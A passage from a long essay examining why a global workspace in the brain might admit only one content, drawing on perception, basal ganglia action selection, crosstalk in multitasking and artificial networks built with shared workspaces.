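A possible objection is that committing to one reading throws away information that Bayesian reasoning would use, since it keeps a probability for every possibility and updates it as evidence arrives. In the field at dusk, the most likely complete reading is a distant horse, but the probability that some animal is near is still 0.6. Suppose that stepping back carries a loss of 1 and staying put beside an unknown animal carries a loss of 10. Someone who used all three readings would expect a loss of 6 from staying put and would step back, while someone who used only the most likely reading would expect no loss and would stay.

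Later evidence makes the loss worse. Suppose a bark comes from the field, which has a probability of 0.5 if the animal is a dog and 0.01 otherwise. Updating the three original probabilities raises the dog from 30% to about 96%. But a system that had set the dog's probability to zero could never raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

The usual reply is that the alternatives disappear from the workspace but not from the modules. *Theory and Dynamics of Perceptual Bistability* (Schrater and Sundareswara, 2006) proposes that the brain rapidly samples alternative readings while we perceive one of them. It discounts the current reading's value over time and switches when it samples a better one. Suppose the distant horse starts at 0.4 and the discount halves this value every second. After one second the horse is at 0.2, so a nearby dog at 0.3 can replace it. Without discounting,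 the dog could never replace the horse unless new evidence arrived.

The guessing experiment also suggests that alternatives survive. If naming one letter had erased the others, a second guess would have been no better than chance. But Vul and colleagues found that responses came from a set of letters selected to different degrees. Similarly, the hidden second meaning that Baars describes for ambiguous words would let a reader recover when the rest of a sentence doesn't fit the first meaning.

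This reply doesn't remove the whole disadvantage. A reading that remains only inside a module isn't available for deliberate planning, so the person in the field might still decide to stay put. A content that expresses the uncertainty would help. "There is an animal out there, and it may be close" is one consistent thought, and it justifies stepping back. The workspace can present the fact that the animal could be either a horse or a dog, even though exclusivity prevents it from presenting the animal as both.

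### Whether one place has to settle it

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argues that the brain doesn't need to reach a single final interpretation. On his multiple-drafts model, different parts of the brain identify different features at different times, and once one part has identified a colour, it doesn't have to present the colour again to an inner audience. Several versions of what happened can exist side by side while the brain revises them, and what a person reports depends partly on when someone asks. If Dennett is right, coherence may not require a stage where every feature comes together.

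The dusk example supports him up to a point, because two modules can solve it by exchanging messages. For each distance, the distance module receives the probability of the most probable complete reading with that distance. This is 0.4 for far and 0.3 for near, so the module picks "far". The animal module receives the corresponding probabilities, 0.4 for the horse and 0.3 for each other animal, and picks "horse". Together, these choices give the distant horse, although neither module broadcast a final reading to the whole system. Computer scientists call this method max-product message passing. It is exact when the connections between modules contain no loops, but with loops it may never settle, or may settle on the wrong answer.

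It also fails when two readings tie, as they almost do for the Necker cube. Suppose one module estimates the depth of the cube's left side and another the depth of its right side. Both receive 0.5 for each reading, so the messages favor neither. If each module breaks the tie at random, they will disagree half the time, and viewers should often see an impossible cube. They don't, so something must link the two choices. Populations of neurons that inhibit each other across several regions could do this without any one region making the choice. Dennett's argument counts against a single place where the brain settles an interpretation, but the modules still need to reach the same one.

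Experiments on rivalry suggest that part of this settling happens within vision. In the macaque recordings that Baars and colleagues describe, the competing pictures affected neurons in several visual areas, but an area that recognises objects was the only one where a decisive majority of neurons followed the picture the animal saw. They also report that removing the prefrontal cortex on both sides doesn't abolish rivalry. The neuronal version of the theory places many workspace neurons in prefrontal cortex, so these findings make it less likely that visual coherence depends on the whole workspace. They fit Baars and colleagues' view that the site of binding varies with the stimulus and the task. The case for a shared channel is stronger when the evidence comes from modules with few direct connections, as when only grammar or the topic of conversation can disambiguate a sound.

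Dennett later accepted a version of the neuronal workspace, and he compared consciousness to fame. A person becomes famous by affecting many other people, which need not happen at a precise moment or place. Similarly, a content could win by influencing much of the brain without first arriving at a central stage. Many people can be famous at once, even though people compete for fame.

### How much a coherent workspace can hold

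Coherence is a good reason for the workspace not to admit incompatible contents at the same time. In 1988, Baars also derived limited capacity from it, arguing that a consistent message must exclude "irrelevant or contradictory messages". But an irrelevant message, such as the smell of coffee while someone looks at a horse, doesn't make the consistent message inconsistent.

Baars's own evidence includes a capacity limit that the need for coherence doesn't explain. He considers a crowded football stadium, which seems to fill consciousness with detail, and explains that each part of the scene helps to predict the rest. Viewers also collect the detail over many eye movements, he adds, and may not hold it all at once. When people get a single glance at small, unrelated objects, however, they can judge the number accurately only up to about four to six. Ten scattered dots don't contradict one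 another any more than the spectators do, so a limit that excludes some of the dots must have another cause.

Some compatible contents seem to be conscious at the same time. Baars and McGovern discuss Bruce Mangan's proposal that vague feelings, such as familiarity or a sense that something fits, may escape the usual capacity limit. Someone listening to a melody can hear it, find it moving and feel that it is familiar, all at once. We would expect this if the workspace excluded only contradictions, but it is also possible that such feelings use very little of the workspace's capacity.

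A better argument from coherence to a small workspace is that more contents take more work to check for consistency. Four contents form 6 pairs, but 100 form 4,950. Checking every pair can still miss contradictions. "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Cleo" and "Cleo is taller than Anna" are consistent two at a time but can't all be true, so a rule that excludes only incompatible pairs would admit all three. In the worst case, a contradiction might involve any combination of contents, and 100 contents have more than $10^{30}$ combinations. Most real contents are unrelated, so the actual amount of checking should be far lower, but it could still favour a small workspace.

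A small workspace can also hide a contradiction instead of resolving it. The "devil's pitchfork" is a drawing with three prongs at one end and two at the other. Each end makes sense separately, but no solid object could have both. Baars observes that people never see the figure as a coherent whole, and that what they see changes as their eyes move around it. Each glance can be consistent because it takes in only part of the drawing. Checking more contents together would take more computation, but a larger workspace could detect contradictions that a smaller one would miss by taking the parts in turn.

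## Second reason: settling conflicts between modules

Someone in the field at dusk who can't tell whether the animal is a horse or a dog can keep both possibilities in mind, but they must either step back or stay where they are. Two modules conflict in this sense when they need to use the same resource in incompatible ways at the same time. The resource could be a hand, the eyes or the voice, since a person can look in only one direction and say only one word at a time.

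Such conflicts can arise even when the modules agree about the facts. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, imagine an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. If food is on the left and water is on the right, the animal can interpret the scene coherently and still have to choose a direction. The need to settle conflicts could therefore be a separate reason for a workspace to admit only one content.

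### Selection for action

Psychologists have often explained attention by the brain's inability to process everything it senses. In 1987, Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann each argued that people would have to select even without that limit. Castiello (1999), in *Mechanisms of selection*, quotes Neumann on the "behavioural chaos" that would follow if people tried to do everything they had sufficient cause to do. Someone picking a piece of fruit from a bowl can see and reach many pieces, but only the chosen one should guide the hand. Psychologists call this **selection for action**.

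Reaching also shows why a compromise can be useless. If an apple lies 20 centimetres to the left and a pear 20 centimetres to the right, a hand guided equally by both would close on the empty space between them. Other actions do allow compromise. For example, a pedestrian who is late for a train on an icy morning can walk faster than is safest on ice but slower than would be best for catching the train. Conflicts therefore call for winner-take-all access only when a mixture of two actions would be worse than either.

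The philosopher Wayne Wu develops Allport's idea in *Attention as Selection for Action*. A person with a football and a basketball in front of them can kick either ball with either leg, which gives four possible kicks. Even if they could process the information for all four at once, they could perform only one at a time. Wu extends the argument to thought. To recall the capital of Germany, for example, a person has to use what they remember about Germany rather than France. The extension seems weaker than the original argument, because nothing physical prevents a person from recalling two capitals at once.

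Selection for action requires choosing one option for each output, but it doesn't limit how much information about the other options is available to the rest of the brain. A person who reaches for the apple can still see the pear, and can hum at the same time. Much of this selection also involves details too fine to need a workspace. Wu observes that an intention to reach for a glass doesn't specify the exact grip, so perception has to supply the measurements that guide the hand. On Wu's account, selection for action can even be unconscious.

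### Habits and the Stroop task

Also in the 1980s, Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that people choose between actions at two levels. The lower level consists of schemas, which are learned programs for familiar actions such as filling a kettle or changing gear. What a person perceives activates schemas, and schemas that need the same resource inhibit each other. A schema runs once its activation passes a threshold. Norman and Shallice called this process **contention scheduling**. It needs no overseer, and schemas with no resource in common can run together, so a driver can change gear while talking.

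The upper level is a supervisory system that raises or lowers the activation of schemas, but contention scheduling still picks the winner. Norman and Shallice thought people need the supervisory system to plan, correct mistakes, do something unfamiliar or dangerous, and resist a strong habit. When it lapses, the habit takes over, so someone who means to drive to the shops on a Saturday may find themselves on the road to work.

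In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues published a computer simulation with a similar division of labour, in which a workspace forms the upper level. It models the **Stroop task**, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "green" in red ink. Reading the word is easy, but naming the ink is slow and error-prone because the word triggers a competing response. The network has four units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names. Its connections from words to names are stronger than those from inks to names, since people read colour words more often than they name colours.

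When the task is to read the word, the network succeeds without its workspace. The word activates its name faster and more strongly than the ink color activates its own, and inhibition between the naming units suppresses the weaker response. Local connections therefore resolve the conflict between the two modules' spoken responses.

After 20 trials the researchers switched, without warning, to rewarding the network for naming the ink. The network kept reading the words, and its errors raised a vigilance signal that activates the workspace. Each error closes half the gap between vigilance and its maximum of 1, while each correct response lowers vigilance by 10%. A single error therefore raises it from 0.2 to 0.6, and it takes 11 correct responses in a row to bring it back below 0.2. For about 30 trials the workspace units fired in varying patterns, and each error destabilised the pattern that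 had produced it. Then one pattern gave correct answers and persisted. In repeated simulations with different starting connections, the network always found such a pattern, usually after 5 to 50 trials.

The successful pattern amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units. To simplify, suppose that the word normally reaches the naming units with a strength of 3 and the ink with a strength of 2. Workspace signals can multiply a unit's input by anything from almost zero to two. If they double the ink's strength and halve the word's, the values become 4 and 1.5, and the same local inhibition now favours the ink. If they doubled both, the values would be 6 and 4, and the word would still win. The workspace can't usefully amplify two rivals for the same output, so this kind of control requires exclusivity between them, but not between contents that affect different outputs.

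At first the workspace stayed active even on trials where the word and the ink agreed, and any lapse in this activity led to an error. With practice, the connections from inks to names strengthened and those from words to names weakened, until the network could name the ink without the workspace. But if the network had to wait until the stimulus had gone before responding, it needed the workspace to keep the information active, even when naming a plain colour.

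This simulation shows how a workspace could reverse the outcome of a local competition. Its only output is the voice, so it can't show whether a workspace serving several outputs would need to hold one content or several.

### Conflicts that people notice

In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella tries to explain why people are aware of some conflicts and not of others. The theory is about felt experience, but its examples are also relevant to access, because people can report one kind of conflict and not the other.

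In the McGurk effect, people watch a speaker mouth "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and they hear "da". The information from their eyes and ears conflicts, but they notice only the result. In contrast, someone carrying a painfully hot plate to the table feels both an urge to drop it and an urge to hold on, and a swimmer trapped under ice feels urges both to breathe in and not to.

Morsella proposes that the conscious cases involve large systems with different concerns, such as getting air or avoiding injury, whose plans can conflict over the skeletal muscles that people move voluntarily. Conscious states let these systems influence those muscles together. Combining information from different senses doesn't distinguish the conscious cases from the unconscious ones, because the McGurk effect does that too. Complexity doesn't distinguish them either, because the reflex that controls the pupils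 is complex and yet doctors can trigger it in patients in a coma. It responds to light, arousal and the distance of whatever a person is looking at, and it keeps both pupils the same size. The pupils have no skeletal muscles, so the reflex can proceed unconsciously.

An experiment reported in *The Essence of Conscious Conflict* supports part of this proposal. Merely sustaining incompatible intentions changed what participants experienced. This links the feeling of conflict to incompatible plans for moving the muscles, but the feeling could be a by-product that doesn't help to resolve the conflict.

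Morsella's examples are hard to reconcile with a strictly exclusive workspace. The person with the hot plate seems to be aware of both urges at once, even though the hand can only hold on or let go. Morsella observes that people in conscious conflicts are aware of the competing inclinations but not of the process that settles them. If so, the exclusion happens after access and before the action. A workspace theorist could reply that the urges alternate too quickly to notice, or that "this hurts, but dinner is worth saving" is a single coherent content. The second reply seems plausible, but it implies that the workspace can hold both sides of a conflict.

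### The wiring argument for a central switch

The strongest engineering argument for a central arbiter is that it requires fewer connections. If each of $n$ modules has an inhibitory link to every other, the network needs $n(n-1)$ links. With a central arbiter, each module needs only one link to the arbiter and one back, for a total of $2n$. For 100 modules, that is 9,900 links without an arbiter and 200 with one. Adding one more module takes another 200 links in the first design and 2 in the second. Redgrave and colleagues take this comparison from earlier work on animal behaviour and robots. They add that engineers, or evolution, can improve a separate arbiter without disturbing the modules it serves.

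The saving in connections matters more in a larger brain. *Layered Control Architectures* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) cites evidence that bigger brains can't be as densely connected as smaller ones, because long-distance links take a lot of resources. In a later paper, Prescott suggests that centralised selection may have been a "forced move" as brains grew.

But the number of links is no reason to prefer one switch to many. Suppose that the 100 modules form ten groups of ten, and that each group competes for a different part of the body. Ten small switches would need 20 links each, for the same total of 200 as a single large one. They would also allow modules in different groups to act at the same time. Redgrave and colleagues point out that most people can walk and chew gum, which they couldn't do if a single switch let only one module act at a time. Separate switches need more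 links when modules compete for several resources, since a module that competes for three would need six links instead of two. Even then, 100 modules would need 600 links, far fewer than 9,900.

Both papers propose that vertebrates have such switches in the **basal ganglia**, a group of structures deep in the brain. Their output neurons continuously inhibit the circuits that generate movement. Modules throughout the brain send signals to the basal ganglia, and the strength of each signal may represent urgency, which would put thirst and fear on a common scale. The winning signal causes the striatum, the main input structure, to inhibit the output neurons in one channel. This releases the selected movement while the others stay inhibited. Different areas of the striatum deal with different parts of the body, so Prescott and colleagues describe the basal ganglia as an array of similar switches.

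Experiments on rats suggest that switching is separate from the ability to make movements. When researchers block the output from the basal ganglia to a midbrain area that turns the head and eyes, rats turn towards anything that touches their whiskers, and bite it if they can. Their movements are well coordinated, but they can't hold them back. Rats with brain damage that keeps the brake on make no spontaneous movements towards anything around them for a day or so. Later they walk, explore and eat again, but they often get stuck in a corner, repeating the same steps and head movements.

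Animals can settle some conflicts with even older circuits. Prescott and colleagues review experiments in which wild rats typically freeze when a threat is more than 10 metres away and flee when it is 5 to 10 metres away and there is an escape route. When the threat is closer than half a metre, the rats switch to threatening cries and then attack. Midbrain circuits appear to organise these responses. Mammals without any forebrain above the hypothalamus still respond defensively to triggers, whether or not the response suits the wider situation. Choosing between fight and flight therefore doesn't seem to require a cortical workspace.

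Independent switches can still produce a bad combination, such as walking forwards while looking backwards. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that at least one higher level must determine which selections go together. They describe a hierarchy that first selects a general course of action, then an action that serves it, and finally a pattern of movement. The top level comes closest to making a single choice for the whole animal, but copies of the same switching circuit could operate at every level.

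A switch also differs from a workspace in what it sends to the losing modules. A workspace sends them the winner's content, while a switch permits one module to act and may send the others only inhibition. The wiring argument supports having a switch, but it doesn't directly support broadcasting the winner's content.

### Crosstalk

Some conflicts are over the brain's internal representations rather than parts of the body. *Multitasking versus multiplexing* (Feng, Schwemmer and colleagues, 2014) describes two pairs of tasks that both occupy the ears, eyes, voice and hands. People can learn fairly easily to repeat words they hear while copy-typing a different text. Reading aloud while taking dictation is much harder. Reading and dictation both need the brain's representations of how words sound and how they are spelled, but for different words. When two tasks use the same representations at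 the same time, they interfere with each other, an effect known as **crosstalk**.

Tasks can interfere even when they share neither a stimulus nor a response. Suppose someone in a Stroop experiment has to name the ink color aloud and also press a button according to the word. The first task connects ink color to speech, and the second connects words to hand movements. But because the person can read, activating the word for the button press also activates its spoken name, which competes with the name of the ink color.

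Because of this kind of indirect interference, a flexible network must either run few tasks at once or learn many separate pathways. A network that can give any of ten kinds of response to any of ten kinds of stimulus has 100 possible tasks. With shared representations, it needs only 20 codes, one for each kind of stimulus and each kind of response. But any two tasks then either use the same code or interfere through a third task, as ink naming and button pressing do, so the network can run only one task at a time without crosstalk. With 100 separate pathways, it could run ten tasks at once, one for each kind of response, but it would have to learn each pathway separately.

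Feng and colleagues simulated networks with less overlap to see how severe the limit would be. The networks had 10 to 1,000 tasks, each a choice between two responses. In the main comparison, each stimulus also sent signals to the responses of a fifth of the other tasks, and three-quarters of these signals favoured the wrong response. Every task had a control unit that could strengthen or weaken its pathway, and all the control units could be active at once. The researchers then searched for the settings that gave the best performance across all the tasks, and counted a task as active if its control unit was at half strength or more.

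With no overlap, the best policy was to run every task. With one-fifth overlap, the simpler of the two models did best with 7 active tasks out of 10, 17 out of 100, and only a little over 20 out of 1,000. In the other model, where evidence accumulated over time and performance depended on the rate of reward, the limit was under 14 tasks out of 1,000. Running too many tasks hurt performance more than running too few.

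A rough calculation helps to explain why a larger network gains so little. Suppose each active task interferes with a fraction $f$ of the others, and a task fails if it receives more than $T$ interfering signals. With $K$ tasks active, each receives about $f(K-1)$ such signals, so

$$K \le 1 + \frac{T}{f}.$$

If $f$ is 0.2 and a task can tolerate two interfering signals, the limit is 11 tasks. The formula doesn't include the size of the network, but a larger network offers more chances to find tasks that overlap unusually little. This may be why the limit grew slowly in the simulations instead of staying fixed.

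These numbers depend on assumptions that are hard to check in a brain. Feng and colleagues support the figure of one-fifth with maps of connections between areas of the macaque cortex, which give 15% and 23%, but acknowledge that the comparison is loose. The proportion of misleading signals is a plausible guess. Both models also allow more multitasking than people can manage, since people usually perform only one or a few demanding tasks at once. Feng and colleagues expect that more response options, feedback connections and additional layers would lower the limit, but didn't simulate these features.

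A later paper, *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, attributes limited multitasking to a trade-off between effective learning and efficient processing. Shared representations let a network apply what it learns in one task to others, whereas separate ones let it run tasks at the same time. *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* analyses this trade-off mathematically. The maximum number of tasks a network can run in parallel can grow in proportion to its size, but under realistic conditions the expected number grows more slowly. Feng and colleagues note that people might learn to name ink colours and press buttons at the same time if they developed a dedicated pathway for one of the tasks, though this would take a lot of practice and give up some of the benefits of shared representations.

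On this account, the limit is a drawback of flexible, shared representations rather than the result of a shortage of hardware. The human prefrontal cortex alone has about three billion neurons, and vision keeps large areas of cortex active for hours. An artificial network that relied on the same kind of sharing would face the same problem, however many units it had. In *Shared versus separated representations*, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues use this reasoning to challenge the view that cognitive control depends on a central mechanism of limited capacity. Jonathan Cohen, one of Feng's co-authors, compares that view to blaming firemen for the fire, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*. Control is present whenever tasks interfere because its function is to prevent the interference.

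Some evidence still supports the older view, including the delay when people respond to two stimuli in quick succession. Feng and colleagues mention more recent accounts that attribute this delay to the instructions participants receive, but they accept that a central limit could exist alongside crosstalk.

Crosstalk may also be a better argument for a narrow workspace than conflicts over the body. Broadcast sends a content to every module, so $f = 1$ in the formula above. If modules could tolerate no interference, $T$ would be zero and the workspace could broadcast only one content at a time. This conclusion depends on whether modules can tell simultaneous broadcasts apart. A radio aerial picks up many stations at once, but a listener hears only one because each station uses its own frequency. If contents in a workspace differed in some similar way, and each module responded only to those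 it could use, several could be broadcast at once.

### Which conflicts are left for the workspace

The brain can settle most conflicts between modules without a global workspace. Perceptual systems settle the conflict between seen and heard speech in the McGurk effect, inhibition between responses can settle the conflict in a practised Stroop task, and the basal ganglia can select between competing movements.

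A workspace is useful when local competition between modules would clearly favor the wrong response. This happens when people name the ink color in the Stroop task, at least until practice changes the connections. It can also happen in new situations, because neither evolution nor learning has yet given the competing responses suitable strengths. A workspace can also keep an instruction active after the stimulus that prompted it has gone.

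Broadcasting is also useful when the relevant information lies in modules that have no direct connection. Whether to drop the hot plate depends on the pain, the distance to the table, and the time it would take to cook another meal. Prescott and colleagues give the example of a dental patient who must not attack the dentist. The patient's defensive circuits respond to pain in the mouth, but the knowledge that the drilling will help comes from elsewhere in the brain. Broadcasting that knowledge would let it influence the competition, while the circuits that control movement could still select the winning response. The patient can listen to the radio while keeping still.

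## Third reason: coordinating the whole system

Keeping still at the dentist's requires one piece of knowledge to reach the right circuits. Many other tasks require several modules to work in turn, each using what the last one produced. People can also carry out sequences of steps they have never tried before, so neither evolution nor practice can have provided the connections for them. Workspace theorists argue that broadcasting one content at a time makes this possible.

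### The broadcast cycle

Suppose someone hears the instruction "double seven, then take away five". Suppose also that one module doubles numbers, another subtracts five, and a third turns numbers into speech. When a number enters the workspace, every module receives it, and each module that can work on it produces a result. One of these results replaces the number in the workspace, and the cycle repeats.

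| Broadcast | Results from the modules | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Doubling gives 14, subtraction gives 2 | 14 enters the workspace |
| 14 | Doubling gives 28, subtraction gives 9 | 9 enters the workspace |
| 9 | Doubling gives 18, subtraction gives 4, speech prepares "nine" | The person says "nine" |

The doubling module needs no connection to the subtraction module, and neither contains the whole calculation. Ten such operations would allow 100 two-step sequences and 1,000 three-step sequences, and the same cycle could run any of them. The modules do need a common format, which reduces the number of translations just as a central switch reduces the number of connections.

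The order of the steps matters, since subtracting first would give 4 instead of 9. Replacing the 7 with the 14 also matters, because if both numbers stayed in the workspace, the subtraction module could work on either and produce 2 or 9. Limiting the workspace to one number prevents this mistake, but so would labeling the 14 as the latest result.

Something must also keep track of the instruction. When the workspace broadcasts 14, the next content could be 28 or 9, and the system can select 9 only by using the instruction and a record of the steps already completed. A workspace with room for a single number can't hold these as well, so either the workspace holds more than the current number or they are stored in some other memory. Even a strictly serial calculation therefore requires the system as a whole to hold several things at once.

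In 2009, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene studied how people carry out arithmetic tasks. *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) reports that their work indicated that unconscious processes can handle isolated operations, but that chaining several requires conscious control. Practice can remove the need for a chain. For example, children learning to add often count up by ones, and later recall the sum from memory, which is faster but less flexible.

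Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, simulated the flexible part of this process with a network of spiking neurons. Sensory processors work in parallel, and a router connects them to responses according to the current task. The router can change its connections quickly but handles one task at a time. When two stimuli arrive close together, the network processes both at the sensory level, and a buffer holds the second result until the router is free. This delays the second response, as happens in people who have to respond quickly to two stimuli in a row.

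Opening one path at a time avoids crosstalk without a separate pathway for each task. But the buffer lets the network hold two contents while routing only one, so the model's bottleneck is in connecting a stimulus to a response.

Each step also takes time. *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* groups the global workspace with several other proposed central processes, including the supervisory system. According to the paper, each of these processes collects information from many modules, lasts a few hundred milliseconds, is highly variable, and can't run alongside another of the same type. At that pace, the three broadcasts in the example would take roughly a second.

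### Finding what is relevant

In the calculation, the instruction named the modules to use, but often nobody knows in advance which knowledge will help. Shanahan and Baars, in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), propose that broadcast can find the relevant knowledge. The **frame problem** began in artificial intelligence as the problem of how a program could work out the effects of an action without reasoning explicitly about everything the action leaves unchanged. Philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor, took it to be the wider problem of how some kinds of thinking can draw on information from any subject without first examining everything a person knows.

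Imagine a cook who discovers halfway through a recipe that there are no eggs. It might help to remember that the neighbours keep hens, when the corner shop closes, or that mashed banana can bind a cake, but not the height of Mont Blanc. Suppose the cook's knowledge is spread over 1,000 modules and it takes 10 milliseconds to check one for anything useful. A central process that checked them in turn would need 10 seconds. If the workspace broadcasts "no eggs", all the modules can check themselves at once, in 10 milliseconds, and only those that find something useful need to compete. Shanahan and Baars describe this as managing massively parallel resources within a serial thread of computation.

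Their proposal shifts some of the difficulty to the modules, which must recognise when a broadcast is relevant to them, and to the competition, which must rank suggestions from unrelated subjects. Both tasks are hard for analogy, to which Shanahan and Baars give particular attention, because a useful comparison may come from a subject with no obvious connection to the problem. Some facts are also relevant only in combination. The neighbours' hens are no use if the neighbours are away, but the module that stores information about their holiday may not respond to a broadcast about eggs. A second broadcast, "ask the neighbours", would let that module respond, so the cycle can find some combinations one step at a time.

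This is mainly an argument for broadcast, but it is also a reason to broadcast little. If the workspace held 1,000 contents and each module had to check them one by one, every module would need 10 seconds, so the slow search would return inside each module. A module could avoid that search only if it had some way to locate the right part of the workspace.

### A shared store that was not small

In *Global workspace theory of consciousness*, Baars (2005) traces his theory to blackboard programs. The best test case among them is Hearsay-II, a version of the speech-recognition program Baars used to show how broadcast can resolve ambiguous sounds. The store its modules used to coordinate their work was not small.

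*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, presents the program both as a way to understand speech and as a general way to coordinate independent processes. Its modules, called knowledge sources, communicated by creating, examining and revising hypotheses on the blackboard. The blackboard had several levels of representation, such as sounds, words and phrases, and a new hypothesis at one level could trigger a module that worked at another.

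Suppose a customer in a hardware shop says something that could be "four candles" or "fork handles". One module could post both phrases on the blackboard as hypotheses, and another could then raise or lower the rating of each based on what the customer had said before. Both hypotheses could stay on the blackboard while the modules worked, even though they are incompatible. Erman and Lesser, in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, count the handling of "competing and overlapping partial solutions" among the blackboard's advantages.

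The earlier program, Hearsay-I, considered alternatives one at a time, starting with the most promising, and had to backtrack when a choice turned out to be wrong. The developers gave Hearsay-II a wider store because this narrow approach dealt poorly with uncertainty. Hearsay-II's modules still cooperated, even though it had neither the tight capacity limit nor the exclusivity of a typical workspace.

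The program did make selections elsewhere. At any moment, many modules might have been able to contribute, and a scheduler chose which to run next. Erman and Lesser include efficient, goal-directed scheduling among the purposes of their design. The program also had to commit to one interpretation of the sentence at the end. It could keep hundreds of hypotheses because it never had to act on them all together.

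Two features made the large blackboard manageable. Every module was working on the same utterance, so the program never had to choose between unrelated goals. The developers had also divided the blackboard into levels by hand, so each module could look only where its own kind of hypothesis would appear. A brain that faces a new problem may have no such levels to guide its modules. A tight limit could take their place, because when the modules share only one content, none of them has to work out where to look. On this view, modules can cooperate because they share content, and the limit makes that content easy to find.

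### Built workspaces that chain operations

Engineers can test these ideas by building networks with workspaces. To measure what a capacity limit contributes, an experiment would need to vary the limit without changing how the modules share information. Few experiments have done this.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built a small network that uses the broadcast cycle to add by counting. An input module puts one of the two numbers into the workspace, an increment module adds 1 to it, and an output module gives the answer. The other number goes to a router, a recurrent network that controls a gate for each module over 20 time steps. To add 9 to 0, the router opens the input gate once, the increment gate nine times, and then the output gate. The network gives only the last digit of a sum, so its answer to 7 plus 5 is 2.

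In the simplest version, the researchers designed the modules by hand and trained only the router, which learned the right sequence for every pair of numbers. A second version, which read handwritten digits and learned its own increment operation, reached 90% accuracy.

The more interesting test used numbers left out of the router's training. For example, the researchers trained it to add numbers from 1 to 7 and then tested it on adding 9. It did significantly better than a transformer and a standard recurrent network in every condition except training on 1 to 7 and testing on 8. Its confidence also took longer to build when it had to add a larger number, as one would expect if it was counting. The other networks produced their answers from the outset and seemed to have memorised them.

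This shows that a network can extend a chain beyond the lengths it has practised, but the comparison was uneven. The workspace network was the version with the hand-designed increment module, while the other two networks had to learn how to add one from examples. Their poorer results may reflect that missing operation more than the missing workspace. The experiment also provides little evidence about capacity, because the workspace always had ten dimensions, enough for a single digit. The router, which sits outside the workspace, had to keep track of how many increments remained.

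A network can also have a workspace without using it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested what the receiving modules do with a broadcast. They built a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module can read only who holds each object, and another only where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" takes two steps. Before each word of its answer, the model goes through four rounds. In each round, every module writes a packet of numbers, and the workspace broadcasts a weighted mixture of the packets to all the modules.

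The four main models answered 98% of new two-step questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one module. This shows that the models depended on the workspace for two-step questions, but the broadcast might still have carried a finished answer for the second module to repeat.

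To rule this out, He and Wu took the packet that the first module had written for one story and put it into the model's run on another. In the story the model was reading, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the story the packet came from, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. A model that ignored the packet would answer "room", and one that repeated a finished answer from it would answer "kitchen". A model that took Bill's name from the packet and looked him up in the current story would answer "hospital". The model gave this third kind of answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

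The packet worked by changing what the second module looked up in its own memory. When He and Wu left the new packet in place but restored that module's original memory queries, the original output returned in all but one of the 2,048 cases. In another experiment, one packet went to three modules that stored people's locations, colours and access rights. In 84% of 1,024 cases, all three correctly combined the packet with their stored information. A single shared content can therefore coordinate several modules that each use it differently.

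Models without competition are the most useful comparison for the question of limits. He and Wu fixed the weights so that every packet contributed equally to the broadcast, and the models still passed the tests. The models needed the right information to arrive before the next memory lookup, but they didn't need to exclude the other packets. This separates competition from sharing, although only two of the four modules had any memory of the story to contribute, so there was little to exclude. He and Wu didn't vary the size of the broadcast, but they list capacity limits among the properties that researchers could test in the same way.

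Good performance by a network with a workspace doesn't by itself show that the workspace helped. In another design, one module could read the whole story and the output could read the workspace directly. With the broadcast to the modules switched off, this design still gave 2,017 correct answers out of 2,048.

### Soft competition, hard competition and size

An older set of experiments varied both the kind of competition and the number of places. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) added a workspace to transformers and to networks of recurrent modules. In the transformers, each position counts as a module. The positions write to a small number of slots and then all read from those slots, instead of reading directly from one another. When a transformer generates a sequence one element at a time, each position can have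 its own copy of the workspace, so that it receives no information from later positions.

In soft competition, each slot takes a weighted mixture from all positions, while in hard competition only a fixed number of the highest-scoring positions can write. Goyal and colleagues compared the two on videos in which objects move around a grid of 36 squares and sometimes cover one another. The network had to identify which square a target object was in at the end. The hard version let five positions write at a time.

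| Network | First answer correct | Correct answer in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.83% | 87.8% |
| Workspace, soft competition | 71.33% | 88.3% |
| Workspace, hard competition | 71.07% | 88.6% |

Shutting the losers out completely made no clear difference. Soft competition did slightly better on one measure and hard competition on the other, but both gaps were smaller than the larger of the two reported margins of variation. The advantage over the ordinary transformer was also small. The capacity limit was loose, since the researchers had condensed each video into ten inputs and the workspace had eight slots.

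The workspace helped more in a task where the network had to detect whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The network divided each image into 256 patches, most of them irrelevant, and again had eight slots. It learned faster than an ordinary transformer and became more accurate. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to the limit, which should force the network to concentrate on the patches with dots. But the workspace also gave the network a memory that lasted from one layer to the next. In a different visual task, erasing that memory at every layer made learning much slower. At least part of the benefit in that task therefore came from keeping shared information, and the same may be true in the triangle task.

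Their best evidence about workspace size comes from a task in which a modular network predicts how balls will bounce. They gave the network workspaces with between 2 and 10 slots and measured how well it kept the balls separate in its internal representation. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and a score near 0 means no better than chance.

| Workspace | Separation of balls | Prediction error |
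|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

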